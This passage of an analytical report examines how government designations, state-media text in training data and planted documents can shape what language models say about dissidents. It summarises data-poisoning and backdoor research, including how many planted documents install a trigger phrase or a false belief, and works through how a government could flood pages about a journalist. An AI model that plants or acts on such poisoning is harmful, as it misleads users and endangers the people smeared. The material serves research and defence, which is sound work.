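The second version is true whether or not Isa took part in terrorism, while the first is true only if he did. A reader can also check each part of the second version against a document. It doesn't show that he is innocent, because Interpol is not a court and did not try him, and Germany's decision came twenty years before the ministry's statement. But it shows that the accusation comes from the government he opposes, and that two outside bodies declined to act on it or treated him as someone in need of protection.

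Publishers other than state media also turn the accusation into a statement of fact. *China slams Interpol for removing red notice against Uyghur terrorist* (2018), an agency report in the Indian newspaper Millennium Post, calls Isa a terrorist in its headline. The article itself says that Beijing "accuses" him of being one, and it quotes a Chinese official who said only that he was "suspected of committing crimes". Even attributing the accusation may not protect him, because his name still appears near the word "terrorist", and a model might learn that association without learning who made the accusation.

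The accusing government also has an advantage in publicity. China's spokesperson could announce the red notice at a press conference, while Interpol could not confirm it to the man named in it. Notices are a small part of what passes through Interpol. In 2025 it handled 27,525 notices of all kinds and 30,015 diffusions, which are requests that one country's police bureau sends directly to others. The bureaus also exchange tens of millions of direct messages a year.

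Interpol reviews every red notice before publication and can refuse one as political, and an independent commission can later order a published notice deleted. Rule changes in 2024 and 2025 restricted oversight of the messages that countries send each other directly. Interpol's secretariat and the commission can now read a message that was not copied to the secretariat only with permission, or if they become aware of a possible breach. EJIL: Talk! warns that a government whose notice Interpol has refused could message other countries the next day to ask for the same person's arrest. Officials could still say they were seeking the person through Interpol, and a chatbot would find no public record to check the claim against.

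China Digital Times' *【CDT报告汇】国际人权顾问组织：红色通缉令沦为中国跨国镇压工具（外二篇）* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which IHR Advisors, a human rights group, accuses the mainland Chinese and Hong Kong authorities of abusing Interpol red notices. Interpol's General Assembly opened in Hong Kong on 30 November, and the city's leader, John Lee, presented a vision of international policing there. *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes that vision as "deeply threatening" for dissidents who have fled abroad.

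### Whom models believe

A chatbot might retrieve both a ministry's statement about someone like Isa and his denial. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models choose between contradictory documents and whether the source matters. They took 373 invented people, organisations, places and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a nationality, to create 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible descriptions. Because everything was invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

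The researchers attributed each description to an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. They asked the model which of two details was right and showed each pair in both orders, since many models favour whichever option comes first or second. For each pair they measured the source preference

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

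where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A rather than B. A positive value means that naming the sources moved the model toward A, so A's source carried more weight than B's.

All 13 models favoured a description with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private persons and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but an academic title made little difference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two details more often than not, although nothing in the documents showed which was correct. With that option, eleven models produced the same ranking as before.

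Repetition could reverse the models' preference for the government source, and repeated text influenced them more than the number of people who agreed. The researchers set a government agency's description against a contradictory one from social media, the least trusted source. When two users gave the same description in separate tables, every model sided with the users, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when the second table was a copy from the same user. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept siding with the government.

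An instruction to consider each source's credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by combining an instruction about credibility with further training, in which a small Gemma model learned to give the same answers with repeated text as it had given without the repetition. When government information was tested against repeated text with no source, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. But it also raised the model's preference for governments over social media users from 3.4 to 9.1 points, which is a drawback for a government's critics.

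If models treat real accusations the same way, a designated critic has two disadvantages. The accusation comes from a government while the denial comes from a private person, and agencies and newspapers repeat the accusation in similar words. Independent media could offset some of this by repeating the denial. However, the experiment used English tables of neutral facts, not accusations. It made the models answer without reasoning first, and it covered only models of at most 72 billion parameters released in 2024 and early 2025. It also put the documents in the model's input, so it is evidence about retrieval rather than training.

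The invented agencies had no reason to lie about anyone's date of birth, whereas a ministry may have strong reasons to misdescribe an opponent. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they acknowledge that special interests can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. The designating government is, however, the best source on who is on its list. A model is right to trust the Russian Justice Ministry on whether it has registered Vishnevsky, but not on whether he serves foreign interests.

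### When the label is deserved

A model that treated every designation as a smear would also mislead its users. Many people are on wanted lists because there is good evidence that they killed or robbed someone. INTERPOL (2026) reports that investigators from 57 countries joined a hunt for high-priority fugitives that led to 21 arrests. An arrest does not prove guilt, and one operation isn't enough to establish what share of notices is sound, but someone about to go into business with a wanted man would want to know about the notice. Attributing a designation to the government can also mislead. If an independent court has convicted a man of bombing a market, "the government calls him a terrorist" understates the evidence against him.

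It is better for a chatbot to say what a designation is based on and weigh it accordingly, because designations differ a great deal. Interpol's staff, who do not work for the requesting government, check a red notice before it goes out. A Hong Kong court issued the warrants against the 19 at the request of the police, before any trial. The Russian ministry decides for itself who is under foreign influence, and according to its own deputy minister's figure, it rarely finds foreign money.

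There seems to be no published audit of how often chatbots, when asked about designated critics, state the label as fact, attribute it or mention a ruling against it. The closest work is *Controlling information in the age of AI*, for which Reporters Without Borders gave more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. None gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. Asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek stressed China's "independent judiciary" both times and never named her. These responses omitted information rather than repeating a label, although DeepSeek's answers about Zhang also adopted the state's account of why people go to prison.

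Other audits focus on the people in power. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would help users criticise their rulers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws. This kind of test can't show how the model would describe someone convicted under those laws.

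## State media in the training data

Most people learn about an official designation from the news, and in many countries the government writes or selects part of the news. In May 2026 Waight and colleagues published six studies in *Nature* on how much of this news models learn from and whether it changes their answers. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The studies that examine models' answers measure how favourably they describe governments, leaders and political institutions, but not how they describe a government's critics, so any conclusion about critics is an inference.

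A government that controls its press for purely domestic reasons can influence models without meaning to. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) quotes Hannah Waight, one of the two first authors, as saying that AI learns from "information environments that have already been shaped by institutions and power".

The researchers chose China partly because they could trace the government's role in the news there. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies send scripts to newspapers, including commercial ones, and the newspapers print them as news. In earlier work, members of the team had identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from such scripts. For this study, the researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved content. Both sets formed their sample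 of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects.

### Official wording in a Chinese dataset

For the first study the researchers searched CulturaX, an open training dataset whose creators cleaned Common Crawl pages and removed duplicates. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. To find copied text, the researchers counted the five-word sequences in each document and compared the counts with those of the state-coordinated articles:

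similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence i occurs in documents A and B. The result is 0 if the two share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted anything from 0.2 upward as a match. Two assistants checked a sample by hand, and among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged 85.6% to involve copying and the other 94.8%.

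By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the term. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The researchers found the same pattern when they used 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and nearly ten years of transcripts from the main television news.

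Waight and colleagues note that the overall figure is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison overstates the ratio because it counts Wikipedia pages by web address but state text by wording. CulturaX may have removed some Wikipedia pages as duplicates while keeping copies from other sites, which a count by address misses. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way as the state's, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

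Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included the central government's portal and Xinhua, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a fiction site. The 12% is probably an undercount because the list of known sites was incomplete, but a developer who filtered out state outlets by web address would still leave most of this text in place.

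Most of the matching pages share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. When the assistants tried to judge whether two matched documents had the same subject, they most often answered that there was no central subject, usually because the web page was a jumble of different items. The 1.64% therefore shows how far official wording has spread, not the number of state articles. Matches also don't depend on the writer's attitude, so a blogger who quoted a long passage from a party communiqué to mock it could produce one.

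### Why there is so much state text

State funding may have helped Chinese outlets rank highly in search results, and it also allows them to let crawlers collect their articles for free. Independent newspapers need subscribers, so many put their articles behind paywalls, and some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. A developer who collects whatever is freely available will tend to get more articles from state media than from independent newspapers.

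Models are more likely to memorise text the more often it recurs. Chinese officials and newspapers use standard phrases for sensitive subjects, and other websites repeat them. Removing duplicate pages can still leave the same standard paragraph on thousands of pages that otherwise differ.

Censorship removes what critics and independent reporters would have contributed to the training data. Suppose 40 web pages mention a certain journalist, and 10 of them repeat the government's accusations. If censors delete 29 of the other 30, the accusations appear on 10 of the remaining 11 pages. To reach the same proportion without deleting anything, the government would have to publish 290 more hostile pages. A model does not simply count pages, but the example shows why deletion can be so effective against someone about whom little has been written. Deletion also leaves nothing for an investigator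 to find, whereas 290 new articles would be conspicuous.

Blocking a website is less effective than deleting it at keeping its text out of training data. A crawler outside China can still copy foreign sites that people inside China cannot open. But the block discourages people in China from writing for those sites, so the training data lacks what they would have written.

Li and colleagues show how much state media text there is beyond China. They took a worldwide list of state outlets, found 1,183 web addresses for them, and extracted every page from those addresses in the FineWeb datasets, which cover 2013 to 2025. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, 118 million articles remained, from 136 countries and in 114 languages. Only 58 million of these are distinct, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl.

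Within the English part, the share of state media pages from controlled rather than independent outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. It jumped again after mid-2024, mainly because independent outlets opted out of crawlers. These figures use the outlets' 2025 classifications for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

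State media make up well under 1% of English pages, but much more in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

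For Norwegian, a high share of state media in the training data doesn't indicate propaganda, because Norway's outlets are independent. The label "controlled" also doesn't identify which government is responsible, since foreign states broadcast in many of these languages. Still, someone who asks in Belarusian about an exiled Belarusian journalist is relying on a model that learned the language partly from state outlets.

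The Chinese figure is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in CulturaX. The two studies used different datasets, filters and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the websites of state news outlets, which leaves out ministries and any company or blog that repeats official text. Waight and colleagues searched for the wording wherever it appeared. Counts by web address probably understate the spread of official text in other countries too, but measuring by how much would require collections of scripted articles like the Chinese one.

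### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce state text. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and a similar number typical of the other pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

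The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. One objection is that official language is so formulaic that a model could guess the ending without having seen it. The researchers checked this by looking at how many ways each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million web pages, and calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

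where pᵢ is the share of cases with continuation i. An opening that always continues in the same way has an entropy of 0. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers with a single standard ending. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models completed them at least as often.

The researchers deliberately chose phrases that were likely to be memorable, so the 3 to 10% is not an estimate of how much state media a model has memorised. Many of the phrases were slogans about Xi Jinping's thought, which a model could have learned from a company's website as easily as from a scripted article. To test the articles more directly, the researchers also tried random three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed, and the models could complete some of them.

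### Training a model on scripted news

A model can memorise a party's slogans without giving answers more favourable to that party, so the third study tested whether state text changes a model's answers. It was the only one of the six in which the researchers altered a model's training. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining on different Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, or web pages without state-coordinated wording. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length, and the web pages matched them in length.

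Each version received up to 64,000 training examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers then trained all three versions and the original model to follow instructions in English. They asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each version's answer or the original's was more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, each version's answer would have been judged more favourable in about half of the comparisons.

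After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China was a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that it was a democracy.

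The 80% measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Individual answers were also erratic. When asked about local elections, the version trained on ordinary web pages claimed that China had a multi-party system, while the one trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules and government influence. But the three kinds of text ranked in the same order when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with the original model's answer. A newer model, Llama 3.1, also became more favourable after training on scripted news.

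One of the journal's referees objected that a small model could be expected to resemble the text it had just been trained on. A commercial model is trained on state news mixed with far more text of other kinds, some of it hostile to Beijing. The authors accepted that the experiment could show only a plausible mechanism. They added that a model tends to give more weight to what it learned last, which in their experiment was the state text. When they translated the instruction training into Chinese, the effect shrank, which suggests that a developer's later training can offset some of it. The experiment is evidence that scripted news has more influence than other Chinese text, but weaker evidence of how large that influence is in ChatGPT. Deliberate poisoning experiments measure more directly how few documents can change a model.

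### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside OpenAI can remove state media from GPT-4o's training data and see what changes, so the researchers compared the model's answers in different languages. In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It had less effect on answers in Japanese and Korean, which share fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. A model answering in Chinese seems to draw more on what it learned from Chinese text, where the party's wording is common.

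If state media in the training data affects a model's answers, the same model should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A developer's general friendliness to China couldn't explain this gap, because the company, the model and the question are the same in both languages. There should be no such gap on subjects that the Chinese state has little interest in.

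In the fourth study, the researchers put 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system to GPT-3.5 in both languages, along with 191 questions about other countries. The questions included whether a leader was a dictator and whether a parliament was a "rubber stamp". Nine assistants who knew Chinese politics compared the answers, reading both in the same language without knowing which had been translated. They judged the answer originally given in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the others. The researchers had registered the design in advance, which limited their ability to pick out a convenient result.

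They then repeated the test on four models, with more questions and a language model as judge. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus; for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 84.0%. The more capable model in each pair had the larger gap, so the problem showed no sign of disappearing as models improved.

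Such a gap could have other causes. Many Chinese people may think well of their country and say so online without state prompting. English-language writing about China may be unfairly harsh, and the comparison cannot establish which answer is more accurate. Developers may also have trained their models more thoroughly in English, so the models give careful, critical answers in English and cruder ones in Chinese. Translation could soften an answer too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the results for other countries were nearly even.

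Two findings support the view that state media, rather than national pride, make models more favourable to China's government in Chinese. Training Llama on scripted news changed it more than training it on ordinary Chinese web pages, which should contain whatever patriotism people express unprompted. Several commercial models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. National pride does not explain this very well, but state media could, because they defend friendly autocracies as well as their own government. However, people who read state media may have adopted the same opinions and repeated them in their own writing. The state would then have influenced the models through its citizens, and the text alone would not reveal it.

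The comparison also cannot separate the effects of propaganda from those of censorship. A Chinese answer might be more favorable because the model was trained on a great deal of praise, or because censors deleted the criticism. The Llama experiment tested only the first possibility, since the researchers added text but removed none.

The fifth study used questions that people had really asked instead of ones the researchers had written. It took 822 messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the messages and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers added the Chinese sites after a referee pointed out that WildChat's users are volunteers and may not be typical. Every commercial model was again more favourable in Chinese.

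In a hand-checked sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, users asked ChatGPT to write something in 46, often a school essay or a work document, and asked for information or an opinion in 29. A favourable slant in that writing could therefore reach people who never used the chatbot. If users publish the text online, it could also enter later training data, with no sign that the wording came from a party script.

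Training text still has much less influence than a developer who answers to Beijing. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. A government can dominate the text in a language only if few people speak it elsewhere, so the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. They asked the same four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, both in each country's main language and in English. They compared the results with each country's score in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

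Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to describe the country favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, descriptions in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly more critical. One possible reason is that competing newspapers tend to publish bad news because readers want it.

This is a correlation across a small number of countries. Only ten of the 37 fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom, among them India, Turkey, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, and neither China nor Russia is in the sample. Countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway or Denmark in wealth, the amount of text online and how much attention developers pay to their languages. However, the result held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, which makes it less likely that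 English-language hostility to autocracies was responsible. It also held with Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet. When they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in those languages.

Other measures of media control gave similar results, including expert ratings of how often a government blocks political information online. A government's technical ability to censor was a weaker predictor than how much it actually censors. Since governments that censor the internet usually control newspapers too, these ratings can't show whether internet censorship or control of newspapers matters more.

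Health ministries also publish standard text in the national language, and a side study on vaccines suggests that this text, like propaganda, influences what models say. The researchers asked models at what age a child should have a given vaccine, using the main languages of 59 countries, and looked at the cases where a country's official advice differed from that of the United States. They estimated that GPT-4o gave the national answer 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country, and 16.8% of the time when 98% did. The effect was measurable but modest, as the models most often gave the American schedule whatever the language.

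The models in these studies are now old. The human ratings, for example, are of answers GPT-3.5 gave in November 2023. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the results on memorised phrases, Chinese and English answers, and the 37 countries, using the newest models available when the paper appeared. They published the replications on the project's website, but their summary of the paper there repeats the figures for the older models, so it does not show whether the gaps have grown or shrunk.

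A smaller gap would not necessarily mean that the state's text had less influence. According to the paper, a company could make a model's answers agree across languages by translating every question internally. The state's text would still be in the training data, but comparing languages would no longer reveal its influence.

### From leaders to critics

A model that praises a government doesn't necessarily disparage its critics. It could call China's local elections fair and still describe an imprisoned lawyer accurately. The findings extend to critics only if state text mentions them, and governments often prefer not to mention them. The most heavily controlled subjects in Chinese news are political meetings and leaders. Censorship, rather than scripted news, would affect a dissident whom the newspapers never name, leaving a model with little information about her instead of hostile claims.

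When state media attack someone by name, as they have with Adrian Zenz, the training data must also contain enough of this text for the model to learn from it. The Llama experiment used 6,400 examples from news about Chinese politics in general, and its questions were equally general. If state media attack a little-known journalist, the model might barely learn her name, or it might learn the accusation easily because nothing contradicts it. None of the six studies shows which is more likely.

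The effect on Llama was strongest in Chinese, so a critic's compatriots would be more exposed to it than foreign readers. This could be particularly damaging for exiles, since the people they are trying to reach would often ask about them in their own language.

The developer's later training may reduce state media's influence on answers about people more than on answers about institutions. In the 37-country study, questions about named leaders showed much smaller differences than questions about countries or institutions, and Claude's answers about leaders were close to even. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. This is a reason to expect a weaker effect on answers about critics, at least when someone asks for an opinion of them. It is less reassuring for factual questions, because an answer that gives no opinion of an activist may still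 state what she was convicted of and omit that the trial was secret.

The same study included some opponents of governments. For each country, the researchers asked GPT-4o to name leading figures in power and in opposition, and used up to two of each. GPT-4o named no opposition leaders for Vietnam or Turkmenistan. But the published results combine the two groups. The judge also had to say which answer reflected better on the country, not on the person, so a harsh answer about an opposition leader could count as favourable to the country, unfavourable or neither.

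One of the state phrases that a commercial model completed almost word for word is used to denounce officials who have broken party discipline. It accuses them of failing to restrain themselves even after the party congress of 2012. Models have learned some of the language of official accusation along with the slogans, though this phrase names nobody and is usually aimed at officials rather than dissidents. Some people also ask chatbots about critics as a group. One WildChat user wrote that "public intellectuals" who criticise the government have ulterior motives, and asked whether too many of them would harm the country.

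Li and colleagues provide a rare count of state text about a group that a government has outlawed. They compared Russian and Ukrainian state media coverage of Crimea, including the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia banned as extremist in 2016, and split the articles into single factual statements. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of the Russian- and Ukrainian-language statements about the Mejlis but only 21.2% of the English ones, because Russia's state media publish far more in English. A model that learned about the Mejlis only from this English coverage would get nearly four statements from Russian outlets for every one from Ukrainian outlets. The count does not measure how hostile the statements were, and it excludes independent media, which have also covered the Crimean Tatars.

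Researchers could test the inference directly by keeping the two-language design but asking about named critics and having judges rate how each answer treats them. Critics of other governments would serve as a control, because a model that was harsher on all critics in Chinese would suggest a cause other than Chinese state media. The researchers would also need to separate critics whom state media attack from those they ignore, because attacks and omissions would produce different kinds of error.

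## How little planted text can change a model

Researchers made Llama 2 more favourable to Beijing by training it further on scripted news and little else. But a commercial model learns from trillions of tokens, and a government that wants to smear one journalist can add only a tiny fraction of them. Experiments on data poisoning (placing text in training data to change how a model behaves) give some idea of how much text would be enough. None of the main experiments planted an accusation against a person, though some resemble a smear much more closely than others.

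### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to change the behaviour of models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to make a model write gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents supplied only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage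 of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Smearing someone may take more than 250 articles. A trigger phrase presumably appears only in the planted documents, so gibberish always follows it, whereas a journalist's name also appears in her own articles and in other people's. Gibberish is also easy for a model to learn because it has no content. A smear works only if the model connects her name with a particular claim and repeats that claim when people ask about her in their own words.

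The finding extends beyond gibberish. When the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. The team did not test whether either behaviour would survive the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot.

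### Planted preferences and medical falsehoods

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) did test whether the effects of planted text survive later training, and one of its attacks is closer to a smear. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and used 0.1% of those tokens to push the models toward one side in 100 comparisons. Half compared competing products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half had a correct answer, and the planted text gave the wrong one, for example that California is larger than Texas. The attack needed no trigger phrase, so the bias could affect anyone who asked.

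The bias about printers was still measurable after post-training. Text planted to make the models comply with harmful requests had no such lasting effect, perhaps because safety training deals directly with those requests but doesn't cover printers. It is just as unlikely to cover a provincial journalist, so the effect of a planted accusation against her might well last too.

Other features of the experiment made the attack easier than a smear would be. The planted text consisted of conversations in which a user asked for the comparison and got the desired answer, so it looked much like the test. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave the planted statement a higher probability than its opposite, which is a weaker result than the model making the statement unprompted. They also planted a lot of text, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is at least a million tokens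 for each comparison if spread evenly. The much lower figure often cited from the study, 0.001%, applies only to making a model produce gibberish. The researchers did not look for the smallest amount that would change a belief.

A 2025 medical study found that planted text increased false claims at that lower share. The researchers inserted AI-written misinformation into the Pile, a widely used training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation in 2,000 articles led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work.

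These articles resemble a smear more than anything in the other two studies, since they made false claims in ordinary prose. But the researchers measured harm across medical answers in general, and a modest rise in harmful content doesn't show that a model has adopted any one claim. A smear of a journalist could be easier to plant than a false claim about vaccines, because the web has a great deal of reliable text about vaccines and very little about most journalists. It would also be even harder to detect, because no standard benchmark includes questions about her.

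In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) suggest that a sustained, high-volume campaign on a political topic could leave lasting biases in later models. They infer this from the medical study and similar work, but did not test it.

### How firmly a model holds a planted claim

Slocum and colleagues planted one specific claim at a time, as a smear would. They usually used 40,000 artificial documents but also tried fewer. The model usually began to adopt a claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Planting a claim during pretraining may take more. The researchers trained a finished model, and the false documents made up half of the extra training data. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and much of the training would come after them.

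Plausible claims were hard to remove once a model had learned them. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and asking it to answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the first often defended it with supporting details from the planted documents. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference. A user who doubts a chatbot's accusation against a journalist and asks it to think again may therefore get the same accusation with more detail.

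The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate planted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller model's internal activity. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and some plausible ones about earlier events. A new accusation against a little-known person resembles the claims it missed, so a developer using this method might not find it.

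In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared claims a model had learned in training with claims in its prompt, the text it receives along with a question. They trained 25 copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each on a different false claim, using 10,000 documents per copy. When they questioned the models' answers and said that authoritative sources disagreed, the 25 copies held on to their claims better than the original model did when the claim was only in its prompt. The copies also held on to them better than a version trained to believe whatever a marked part of the prompt contained.

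When the original model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always said where the claim came from, but the copies that had learned a claim in training stated it as their own knowledge. By analogy, a chatbot that retrieves a ministry's accusation may name the ministry, while a model that learned the accusation in training has no retrieved source to name.

The copies trained on a single claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. A few hundred false pages in pretraining would probably not have this side effect, which is another reason not to treat the copies as a close imitation of pretraining.

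### 240 pages against 60

Suppose 60 independent web pages mention a journalist, and none of them accuses her of anything. A ministry then announces that a foreign government paid for her reporting, and 240 other pages copy the accusation. A developer collects all 300 pages in a corpus of 189 million documents, the size of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The accusation's share can then be calculated in two ways:

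share of the corpus = a / N = 240 / 189,000,000 ≈ 0.0001%

share of the subject = a / (a + b) = 240 / (240 + 60) = 80%

Here a is the number of pages with the accusation, b the number of other pages about her, and N the number of pages in the corpus.

The accusation's share of the pages about the journalist may matter more than its share of the whole corpus, because a model learns by predicting text. A page about football contains almost no information about what usually follows her name, so the model depends mainly on the 300 pages for that. If the developer doubles the corpus by adding pages that never mention her, the accusation's share of the corpus halves, but its share of the pages about her stays at 80%.

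This would also help explain why Souly and colleagues did not need more poisoned documents for larger models. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but that text did not contain the trigger phrase, so gibberish still followed the phrase in every document where it appeared.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims in the training data conflict, which one a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears. In the closest test involving people, *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each in different styles, with conflicting birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. After further training on equal numbers of each version, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the social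 media version 60.7% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers attributed the biographies to invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added texts that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's version for other people too, even though each group had only one biography of each of them. A state news agency publishes many accurate sports results and weather reports, which agree with the rest of the web. If pretraining works in the same way, this agreement could make a model more inclined to accept the agency's accusations.

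Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made little difference whether their documents named respected institutions, invented ones or none. The results may be compatible, because the planted documents in Slocum's study all supported the same claim. The model did not have to choose between rival sources, unlike a model trained on the conflicting biographies.

Even an 80% share has little effect if there is too little text to learn from. The 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish, so they don't show that 240 pages could teach it an accusation. At 500 tokens a page, the 240 pages contain 120,000 tokens, about an eighth of the smallest amount at which implanted claims usually began to take hold. A model might learn neither the accusation nor the journalist's work. But a government could easily plant 2,400 pages instead. The accusation would then fill 1.2 million tokens and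 appear on 98% of the pages about her, while making up only about 0.001% of the corpus.

Models seem to have some tendency to favour the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. Such models tend to prefer the correct answer, even when the two are equally frequent. This may not help the journalist. Correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, which a model can learn and apply, but no general rule reveals whether she took foreign money.

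No one seems to have published the most direct test, which would put accusations against rarely mentioned people into pretraining data and vary what share of the pages about each person contain the accusation. Without that test, the 80% figure is a reason for concern, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a model is to repeat the accusation.

### What would blunt the effect

Developers remove duplicate pages mainly to avoid wasting training on the same text, but doing so also limits what a government can gain by repetition. How much it helps the journalist depends on how closely the 240 pages resemble one another and how many of the 60 independent pages reach the corpus:

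| What happens to the pages | Pages with the accusation | Other pages about her | Accusation's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The developer removes nothing | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| All 240 are exact copies, and one remains | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| There are 40 versions with six copies each, and one of each remains | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All 240 differ, and half of the independent pages block crawlers | 240 | 30 | 89% |

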